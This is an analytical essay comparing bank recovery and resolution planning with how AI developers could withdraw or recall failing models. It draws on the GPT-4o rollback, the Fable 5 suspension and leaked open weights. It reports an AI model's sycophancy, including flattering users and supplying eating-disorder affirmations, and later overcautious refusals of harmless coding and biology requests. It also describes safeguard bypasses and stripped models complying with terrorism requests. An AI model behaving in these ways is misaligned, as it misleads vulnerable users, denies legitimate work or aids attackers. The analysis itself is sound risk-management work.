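# Irreversible failures and the limits of recovery planning at AI developers

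## What a bank recovery plan assumes

In a recovery plan, a bank that is still in business works out how it would restore its finances after a severe loss. Large banks have had to write these plans since the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors review them, send back the weak ones and expect an update at least once a year. Companies that develop advanced AI systems also have to prepare for severe failures, and the bank's plan is a natural model because its rules are public and real crises have tested it. How much of it an AI developer can use depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in the case of a bank.

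### Recovery and resolution

The main European text is *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), better known as the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. Article 5 requires a bank to plan measures "to restore its financial position following a significant deterioration". The bank must include a wide range of options and test them against scenarios of severe stress, some affecting the whole financial system and some only the bank. It may not count on a government rescue. The bank's board approves the plan, and the supervisor then has six months to judge whether the measures would probably work, and quickly, even if other banks were carrying out their plans at the same time. A bank with a serious gap in its plan normally gets two months to fix it. If it can't, the supervisor can order it to change its business, for example by taking less risk.

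A resolution plan is for a bank that is past recovery. In resolution, public authorities take over the handling of the failing bank. They may sell parts of it or turn its debts into shares (a "bail-in"), so that payments and deposits keep working while owners and lenders take the losses. In the EU, a public authority writes this plan using information from the bank. In the United States, the bank writes it, and it is popularly called a "living will". The international standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), also distinguishes the two plans. It was published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The distinction matters for AI developers because the firm itself carries out only the recovery plan.

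Both kinds of plan were responses to the events of September 2008. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2016) traces the American rules to the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had $700 billion in assets, more than 7,000 legal entities and over 900,000 derivatives positions. Lehman's officials thought that dissolving the firm might take six months, with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On September 14 they learned that they would not get this support, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. A day later, a $62 billion fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its investors would lose money, and investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds over the rest of the week. On September 16 the Federal Reserve, which had refused to support Lehman, agreed to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan.

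Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, with its living wills, in 2010. The FSB adopted its standard in 2011 and the EU followed with the directive in 2014, whose first recital gives the motive: governments had lacked the tools to deal with failing banks and had saved them with taxpayers' money. (The EU amended the directive in 2026. Going by the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*, the main change is in how to pay for the resolution of small and medium-sized banks.)

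### A bank recovers on paper

A hypothetical bank has 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighting counts a risky loan at about its full value and a very safe bond at little or nothing, so the total reflects risk more than size. The bank also has 12 billion euros of core capital, which is the owners' money, or roughly what would remain if the bank sold everything it owns and paid everything it owes. Losses reduce capital first, and depositors are safe as long as some is left. The bank's capital ratio is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, or 12%.

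The bank's recovery plan has a trigger at 9%. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks and their supervisors, covers such triggers in its *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021). Under these guidelines, a bank should set its capital triggers above the level at which supervisors could intervene, and generally above its regulatory safety buffers too. It also needs triggers for liquidity (whether it has the cash to meet withdrawals), profits and loan quality.

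Now suppose 4 billion euros of loans go bad. Capital falls to 8 billion and the ratio to 8%, which breaches the trigger. The bank has one business day to alert its board and one more to tell the supervisor. Nothing else happens automatically. The EBA treats a breach as an alarm, partly because some breaches are false alarms, and the board may decide to do nothing if it can explain why. In this case the board acts, and the bank issues 2 billion euros of new shares. It then sells a business unit for 1 billion above its book value, which adds 1 billion to capital and removes 10 billion of risk-weighted assets.

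| Step | Core capital (€bn) | Risk-weighted assets (€bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 100 | 12.0% |
| After the loss | 8 | 100 | 8.0% |
| After the share issue | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After the sale of the unit | 11 | 90 | 12.2% |

Even if nobody had bought the shares, the sale alone would have left 9 billion of capital against 90 billion of assets, a ratio of 10%, which is still above the trigger.

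Recovery here means that the bank can absorb another loss, not that it got back the 4 billion euros. The old shareholders lost that money. New shareholders put in 2 billion and the buyer of the unit paid 1 billion over book value, which leaves the bank with 1 billion less capital than it started with. Its capital ratio is still slightly higher than before because its risk-weighted assets fell by a tenth.

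### What has to be true for the plan to work

The loss has to be measurable in money. In the example, the bad loans cost 4 billion euros and the new shares bring in 2 billion, which makes up for half the loss. The rules reflect this requirement. Under Article 9 of the directive, the triggers relate to the bank's financial position, and the FSB asks for scenarios about capital shortfalls and liquidity pressure.

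Someone also has to be able to absorb the loss. The invented bank started with 12 billion euros of its owners' money. If it had lost 15 billion, issuing 2 billion in shares would still have left it insolvent. Under the European Union directive, shareholders would then bear losses first, followed by creditors, but no creditor may lose more than in an ordinary insolvency.

A recovery plan also assumes that the bank controls the measures in it. A board can decide to issue shares or sell a unit, and it can prepare both years ahead. Its control is never complete, because investors have to be willing to buy the shares and some sales need a regulator's approval. The EBA tells banks to allow for such obstacles when they set their triggers.

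Finally, a recovery plan assumes that the bank will have time to act. This assumption worried the EBA most when it revised its guidelines in 2021. Experience had shown that triggers often tripped too late and that banks often set them too close to the regulatory minimum to give much warning. Delay also makes the levers less effective, because investors become less willing to put money into a bank as it gets closer to breaching its requirements.

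### Two banks in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served the venture capital industry, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023 it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion, and that it would raise new capital. These two moves are close to those in the worked example. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the share price fell 60% the next day. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day the Californian regulator closed the bank.

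This case is a little unfair as a test of recovery planning because the bank had prepared so badly. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from the review of its own supervision, reports that the bank had failed its internal liquidity stress tests, had no workable plan for finding cash under stress, and changed the assumptions behind its risk measurements when they showed too much risk. About 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, so nearly every large customer had a reason to run.

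The speed of the run is harder to blame on bad management alone. Federal Reserve examiners had judged that the bank could handle $16 billion of withdrawals in a single day, according to a state regulator's report summarised by the National Law Review. Customers withdrew more than two and a half times that. The European timetable allows one business day to alert the board and another to tell the supervisor. If the run itself had been the first breach, the bank would have been shut before the second deadline passed. The bank's announcement of its remedy set off the run. A recovery measure that works in a calm month can do harm in a nervous one, because using it reveals that the bank needs help.

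Credit Suisse is the better test because its preparations looked good. It was one of the world's systemically important banks, and FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had rated its recovery plan green. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023) gives FINMA's definition of such a plan as a set of measures that would let the bank carry on "without government intervention". In October 2022 clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, which the bank covered from its own reserves. A second wave of withdrawals came in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. On March 15, 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank jointly stated that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By March 19 it was no longer viable because it lacked liquidity, although its capital ratios were still above the required level.

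So a capital trigger like the one in the example might never have tripped. FINMA (2023) blamed the loss of confidence among clients and investors on repeated scandals, management errors and a strategy the bank never properly carried out. A loss of confidence does not appear on a balance sheet until people start to withdraw their money. According to the FSB review, a full bail-in would have reopened Credit Suisse with a core capital ratio of about 44%, more than three times that of the healthy bank in the example. The Swiss authorities had this resolution ready but doubted that it would end the crisis of confidence, and they arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS instead.

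FINMA later acknowledged that Credit Suisse had also been unable to carry out some measures in the approved plan as intended, according to GRIP's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. Measures beyond the board's power stabilised the bank. The government issued an emergency decree that took away the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger with UBS, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. The central bank offered two new credit lines of up to 100 billion francs each.

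Losses also did not fall in the planned order. Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares, while a class of bonds meant to absorb losses, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, was written down to zero. More than 50 billion francs of other debt that a bail-in could have turned into capital was neither written down nor converted.

Jeffery Zhang argues in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* that regulators will not try an untested tool in the middle of a panic, noting that the two main American resolution provisions have gone unused for fifteen years. The FSB, by contrast, holds that the framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable option, even though they preferred another. The FSB was assessing its own standard, so its conclusion calls for some caution, but its evidence that the resolution was ready is fairly specific. Swiss officials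 had drafted the legal order and valued the bank twice, and the foreign authorities involved had confirmed that they would support it. This evidence doesn't refute Zhang, because officials may still be unwilling to use a tool that is ready. The dispute hardly matters for recovery plans, because recovery had already failed by the time anyone had to choose between resolution and a merger.

### What the public does not get back

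Money cannot repair all the harm a bank failure causes, so the contrast with irreparable harm from AI developers is not sharp.

The sums governments announce in a banking crisis overstate the permanent cost because they are mostly loans, guarantees and spending limits. In October 2008, Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets, and the assets it bought had some value. Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans by the end of May 2023, and in August UBS gave up the government's guarantee against losses.

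Other losses are permanent. Suska quotes two legal scholars who call Lehman's bankruptcy the event that triggered the Great Recession. A worker who spent a year unemployed in that recession did not get the year back when a rescued company repaid its loan. A bank's recovery plan doesn't cover that loss either, because it is meant to restore the bank. The rules' drafters knew that prevention was also necessary. The European Union directive presents recovery and resolution as an addition to stronger capital and liquidity buffers, on the ground that no set of rules can keep every bank out of trouble.

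A bank and an AI developer therefore differ only in degree, since both can cause damage that no plan can reverse. They may differ in how much of the possible damage is irreversible, and in whether the damage could exceed everything the company is worth.

### From banks to AI developers

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of examples until the model does its tasks well. To run the model, a computer combines the weights with whatever the user has typed. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying the file is cheap, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can also train it further to change how it behaves.

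A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users send requests and get answers, but the weights stay on those servers. This gives the developer powers much like a bank's. It can watch for misuse, close an account, replace a faulty version or switch the model off. Withdrawal means ending further access through channels the developer controls.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, keep their data private, study how the model works and adapt it to uses the developer never thought of, without depending on the company's prices or survival. The developer can still withdraw the model by taking down its own download page, but a recall would mean getting back or disabling the copies that other people already hold.

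A gate is a check before a step such as a release, together with someone who has the authority to stop the step if the check fails. Unlike a recovery trigger, which trips once the bank's position has begun to worsen, a gate applies before the step is taken. The board is also free to do nothing after a trigger trips, whereas a step at a gate does not go ahead if no one acts.

Some failures at an AI developer are much like a bank's. If a hosted model breaks down for a week and customers leave, the company can refund them and raise money from investors to cover the gap. The loss can be measured in money, investors can absorb it, the company still controls the servers, and a week is long enough to act. Other failures, such as the theft of the weights, are much less like a bank's. A developer has to tell the two kinds apart before deciding which failures to leave to recovery and which to prevent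 beforehand. For each possible failure, it can check which of the four assumptions would still hold: that the loss can be measured in money, that someone can absorb it, that the developer still controls the systems it needs to respond, and that there is time to use them.

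## Sorting failures by what can still be undone

When an AI developer says it has recovered from a failure, it could mean any of three things. Its operations may be back to normal, with servers running and customers paying. It may have regained control of its model, so it can again decide who uses the model, change it, or switch it off. Or the people the failure harmed may be as well off as they were before. A bank's recovery plan deals with the first kind of recovery, because it concerns the bank's own finances.

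A developer can restore one of these without the others. Suppose a thief copies a company's model weights on a Monday, and by Friday the company has closed the hole in its network, calmed its customers and found money for the lawsuits. Its operations have recovered, which would count as success under a plan that measured recovery by revenue. But the thief still has the weights and may not use them against anyone until the next month.

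### Four questions to ask about a failure

A developer can sort its possible failures by asking the same questions about each one:

1. Can it stop further exposure, so that nobody else can use the faulty or dangerous model or suffer from its use?
2. Can it recall the copies that other people already hold?
3. Can anyone repair the harm, or only compensate for it? A refund repairs an overcharge, while a payment to a bereaved family does not bring anyone back.
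4. How long does each of these take, and does the harm develop faster?

These questions adapt the assumptions behind a bank's plan to a model. Stopping exposure and recalling copies depend on control. Repair depends on whether the loss can be measured in money and whether someone can absorb it. The time has to include how long the developer takes to notice the failure and decide what to do, because people are exposed as soon as the failure begins.

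### Withdrawal and recall

The makers of most products can attempt both a withdrawal and a recall. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes stops selling the car, which is a withdrawal, and asks owners to bring theirs in, which is a recall. Some owners never come, but each repair leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road. Model weights are different because someone who returns the file can keep a copy.

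The EU's AI Act provides for both withdrawal and recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to keep an AI system from reaching the market. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, or to disable it or take it out of service, once customers have it. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do either. Because a recall is defined by its aim, a developer could arguably meet the definition by asking everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model to delete it, even if it had no way of telling whether they had.

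The Act also distinguishes recalls from withdrawals slightly differently than this section does. Switching off a hosted model for existing customers might count as a recall under the Act, since it disables something they already use. "Withdrawal" is the better term because those customers never held the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer that stops distributing an open-weight model makes it harder to get, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

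### Six failures

The table gives typical answers for six failures. The last column shows whether a developer could leave the failure to its recovery plan.

| Failure | Stop further exposure? | Recall copies? | Repair the harm? | How long? | Leave to recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a hosted model | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Not needed, as the weights never left | Mostly, unless someone acted on a harmful answer | Days | Yes, if the likely harm is minor |
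| Bypass of a hosted model's safeguards | Yes, by blocking the method or switching the model off | Not needed for the weights, but users keep their answers | Depends on what users obtained | Hours to switch off, weeks to fix | Only if the bypass gives little dangerous help |
| Stolen weights | No, because the thief can run the model elsewhere | No | Depends on what the thief does | The thief may finish before anyone notices | No |
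| Open-weight model later found dangerous | In part, by taking down the download page | No | Depends on what users do | Minutes for the page, no end date for the copies | No |
| Attack on infrastructure | Sometimes, by closing the attacker's account | Not if the attacker has the weights | Services can return, but lost lives cannot | Hours to months | No, except for brief outages that injure nobody |
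| Mass deaths | Perhaps in time to prevent more deaths | Not if the attacker has the weights | No | Never | No |

Withdrawing a model does almost nothing about stolen weights. The developer could switch off its own hosted version, but this would cut off its paying customers and leave the thief's copy running.

An attack on infrastructure is harder to classify. Engineers can often reconnect a power grid within hours, but a hospital patient may have died while the power was off. The AI Act's list of serious incidents includes both a person's death and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, evidently on the assumption that some disruptions can't be undone.

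One failure in the table can also lead to another. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards may use the model's help to attack a power grid, and the attack may kill people. A developer should therefore sort each failure by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause. A developer that considers only how easily it could switch the model off will classify every bypass of a hosted model as recoverable, including one that has already helped somebody build a weapon.

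### OpenAI reverses an update

The GPT-4o update is about as favourable a case as a developer can hope for. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling it out on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a hosted model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

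The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and chief executive Sam Altman promised that paying users would get it later on Tuesday (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the fault. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Before the launch, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update.

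The update barely affected OpenAI's operations or its control of the model. OpenAI had kept the earlier version, the update ran only through its own service, and customers never lost access to ChatGPT. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI took roughly three days to be sure there was a problem and one to roll back the update, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster rollback.

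### Anthropic switches off two models

Anthropic had much less time to prepare for its withdrawal in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

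Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

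Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, posted its own notice about half an hour later. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. A developer that sells through other companies' servers needs their cooperation to withdraw a model, and Anthropic got Amazon's the same evening.

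The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious. Every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

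Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its account is more detailed than the government's letter, which did not explain the security concern. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre also agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The bypass was probably minor. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but little evidence of how it would deal with serious harm.

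Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Software that depended on it broke. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) reports that requests sent through a gateway run by the web-hosting company Netlify began to fail. Subscription fees, at least, can be refunded. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that customers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 could get partial refunds, but could not confirm this with Anthropic.

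On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out these terms in a letter, adding that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases.

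The restored service was a little worse for ordinary users. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users also found Fable 5 would no longer answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and would have to pay extra for it after July 7, a date Anthropic moved to July 12 after complaints.

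Anthropic could switch the models off in one evening but needed the government's permission to switch them back on. Banks have a similar problem with recovery measures that require a regulator's approval. A developer that plans to restore its service after a withdrawal should allow for the possibility that someone else will decide when it can do so.

### What the withdrawals left in place

Neither company could take back the answers its model had already given. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. In one exchange described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Someone who really was ill could have received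 the same reply, and a later rollback would not have helped them if they had already acted on it.

Fable 5's users also kept what the model had written for them, and some of them published it. Glint Research's *Fable 5 traces*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains 4,665 examples from 60 coding sessions. Its makers offer it partly for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its skills. One version of the collection, *Claude Code traces preview*, says it contains the logs its makers could get "before it was taken away".

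*fable5*, by the Hugging Face user owj0421, listed about 38,200 downloads of the main dataset around the end of June. By then the dataset's own makers had also lost control of it, because someone had posted an exact copy. CompactAI, in *Glint Research*, asked that person to delete the copy or credit the original, but admitted it didn't feel like filing a copyright claim.

Nobody could rebuild Fable 5 from a few thousand coding examples, and most of these examples record ordinary programming work. But the withdrawal would have had just as little effect on saved answers that explained how to attack a power grid.

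Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate bypasses. This lets it review what a suspicious user asked and what the model answered. It would have no such record if a thief ran stolen weights on private machines.

### What a recovery plan may carry

The table supports a fairly strict rule. A developer may leave a failure to its recovery plan only if it can restore its operations, its control of the model and the condition of the people harmed before the harm is past repair. The time available starts when the failure does. Stolen weights fail this test because the developer cannot restore its control of the model, even if the thief has not yet hurt anyone. Mass deaths also fail it, even if the developer never lost control of the model, because it cannot restore the condition of the people harmed.

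OpenAI uses a similar test to choose which dangerous capabilities to prepare for. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (an addition to existing risks) and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers harm that arrives too fast for a response as well as harm that no response can repair. A risk must meet all five criteria, so permanent but mild harm does not qualify.

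The stricter rule is difficult to apply without a severity condition like OpenAI's, because almost any failure of a product with hundreds of millions of users could do lasting harm to somebody. Taken literally, the rule would keep even the GPT-4o update out of a recovery plan, although OpenAI reversed that update within days.

A developer can deal with this by treating the two parts of the failure separately, relying on a rollback to restore the service and testing beforehand for the harm that a rollback would come too late to prevent. OpenAI did much the same after the GPT-4o episode, when it added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if other measurements looked good. How much testing a developer should do for such a failure depends on how severe and how likely the lasting harm is.

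Developers need to make a similar judgment about bypasses. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A developer could rely on recovery for a bypass like that.

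Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity of such a bypass. That would help limit the damage, but the attack would already be under way, so a developer has to do most of its work on such failures before releasing the model.

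## What happens to weights after release or theft

To publish a model, a developer usually uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face. Everyone who downloads them gets a complete, working copy and can give it to others without using the site. A theft or a leak starts the same process without the developer's consent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. The evidence therefore comes mostly from deliberate releases and from leaks of files that a developer had shared with a few people.

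### From one file to many copies

The developer can see the most about a model's spread just after release. Hugging Face counts downloads, and gpt-oss-120b gets at least 3 million a month. The count doesn't show how many people have the model, because one person may download it repeatedly and one company may copy a single download to hundreds of machines. If the developer takes down the model's page, nobody can download it from there anymore.

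By the time a developer tries to take down released or stolen weights, other people may have posted mirrors, which are copies of the file on other pages. The developer can search for these and ask each site to remove them. Weights shared by torrent are harder to remove because the people who download the file also send pieces of it to one another. No central server holds the file, so no single company can remove it.

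Many people also alter a model before they post it. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on a cheaper computer. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular purpose, such as legal drafting or a minority language. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face as of October 2025. They identified about 1.03 million direct links between a model and another made from it. Starting from 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on their use, they traced 133,812 descendants within ten generations, an average of about 70 per original.

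A developer can easily find a model built from its weights only if whoever made it posts it publicly and names the original. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, makes the same point about monitoring altered models. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights alone, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer can also hide a watermark, or identifying mark, in a model or its outputs, but quantisation, fine-tuning and merging can make many watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models and found no mention of any technique for tracing copies.

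Many copies never appear in public. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, points out that people can run these models without an internet connection, where the developer cannot monitor them. The developer also lacks the powers it would have over a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes limiting how much someone uses the model and investigating abuse among those powers.

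Developers can still gather some indirect evidence of misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest that developers watch for abuse of similar hosted models, check the altered versions that people post, and share incident reports. Their framework has some credibility here because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. A developer could learn of a new kind of misuse from these signals, but could rarely determine who was responsible or how many people were involved.

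| Where the copy is | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own download page | The number of downloads | All further downloads from that page |
| A mirror on a public site | The page, if it finds it | Downloads from that page, if the site cooperates |
| A torrent | The link, if it is public | Very little |
| An altered version on a public site | The page, but perhaps not which model it came from | Downloads from that page, if the site cooperates |
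| Another company's servers | That the company offers the model | Only what the company agrees to or a court orders |
| A private computer | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer usually finds out about a leak soon, because the person who leaks a model tends to want other people to have it. Someone who steals a model for their own use has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer may not know there is a copy to look for.

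### Refusals and fixes

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they usually add filters to hosted models. The filters are separate programs, so someone who has the weights can run the model without them. The refusals are part of the model, but that person can remove them with further training, the same process used to make a model better at tasks such as drafting contracts. The effort this takes varies, and a developer can measure it before release. But Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards of any model.

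Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A company that adapts a model for customer service could, without noticing, make it more likely to help with an attack.

Most people don't have the skill to remove a large model's refusals, but a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a small pilot in which the organisation sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Across the whole test, 57% of the answers were full refusals. Two models that outsiders had stripped of their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Because the pilot was small and removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, the result is better evidence of how often these models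 comply than of how capable they are.

Both stripped models were available from mainstream sites. US Representative Andy Ogles spoke of a kind of black market after he and other House members watched a demonstration of similar models in April 2026. According to WYSU, though, people can get such models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

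A later fix has a similar weakness, because the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but has to rely on people to install it. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, by contrast, its users got the older version whether they wanted it or not. A hospital that learns of a security flaw in its open-weight model has a good reason to install the fix, but someone who chose the model because it would help with a crime has a good reason to keep the old version.

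### Three attempts to take weights back

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, but only to researchers it approved case by case. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a letter in which the two senators complained that the full model had appeared online within days of its restricted release.

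Meta tried to use copyright law to limit the model's spread. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, a company acting for Meta asked GitHub to cut off access to a repository called llama-dl, which it said hosted the model or helped people download it. The notice also alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository were infringing. GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories.

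Meta's single takedown letter to GitHub had a large effect, but it didn't last. The affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material, and GitHub restored it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Plagiarism Today found no sign that Meta had done so. The takedown briefly made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub, but GitHub had no control over the torrents. Meta later published other Llama models for anyone to download.

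The French company Mistral didn't really try to get its leaked model back. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it resembled Mistral's work and performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. According to VentureBeat, Mensch said the file was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it doesn't stop people from using the leaked file.

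Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the person who posted the model "might consider attribution". The files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. In the replies to Mensch's comment, one user wrote that others had already converted the model back to a more precise number format several times. This conversion makes further training easier, though it doesn't restore the precision lost in quantisation. Mistral got some publicity and possibly some credit, but it had no control over the copies.

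Microsoft acted much faster over WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024. They took it down within hours because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity, or abusive and hateful output. The team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process, according to Android Authority. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had little legal ground for asking them to stop because it had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it.

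OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, began serving WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it came out. After Microsoft decided the model was not ready and withdrew it, OctoAI kept offering it and published its own toxicity tests. Microsoft's withdrawal removed the official copy and warned people that a test was missing, but the model remained easy to get.

These three cases are weaker evidence than they may appear, because none of the models was especially dangerous and none of the companies seems to have gone to court. If a company and several governments were frightened of a model, they might remove many more copies. But they would still have to start after the copying had begun, and copies of WizardLM-2 spread beyond Microsoft's control within a few hours.

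### What the law can reach

A developer can attach a licence to its weights that forbids certain uses, but it can only sue violators it can find. Someone who receives an altered model also has to know that the restriction exists, and Xu and colleagues found that this information disappears quickly. An altered model gets its abilities from the original's weights, but its maker has to copy the licence terms onto the new model's page by hand. The share of models that still show evidence of a restriction halves about every 1.31 generations, so only about one in eight would still show it after four.

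Xu and colleagues also found that public information was enough for an outsider to identify the restrictions on 38% of models after one generation and 9% after seven. An unmentioned restriction may still be legally binding, but a user can break it in good faith, and a court would find it harder to decide who was responsible.

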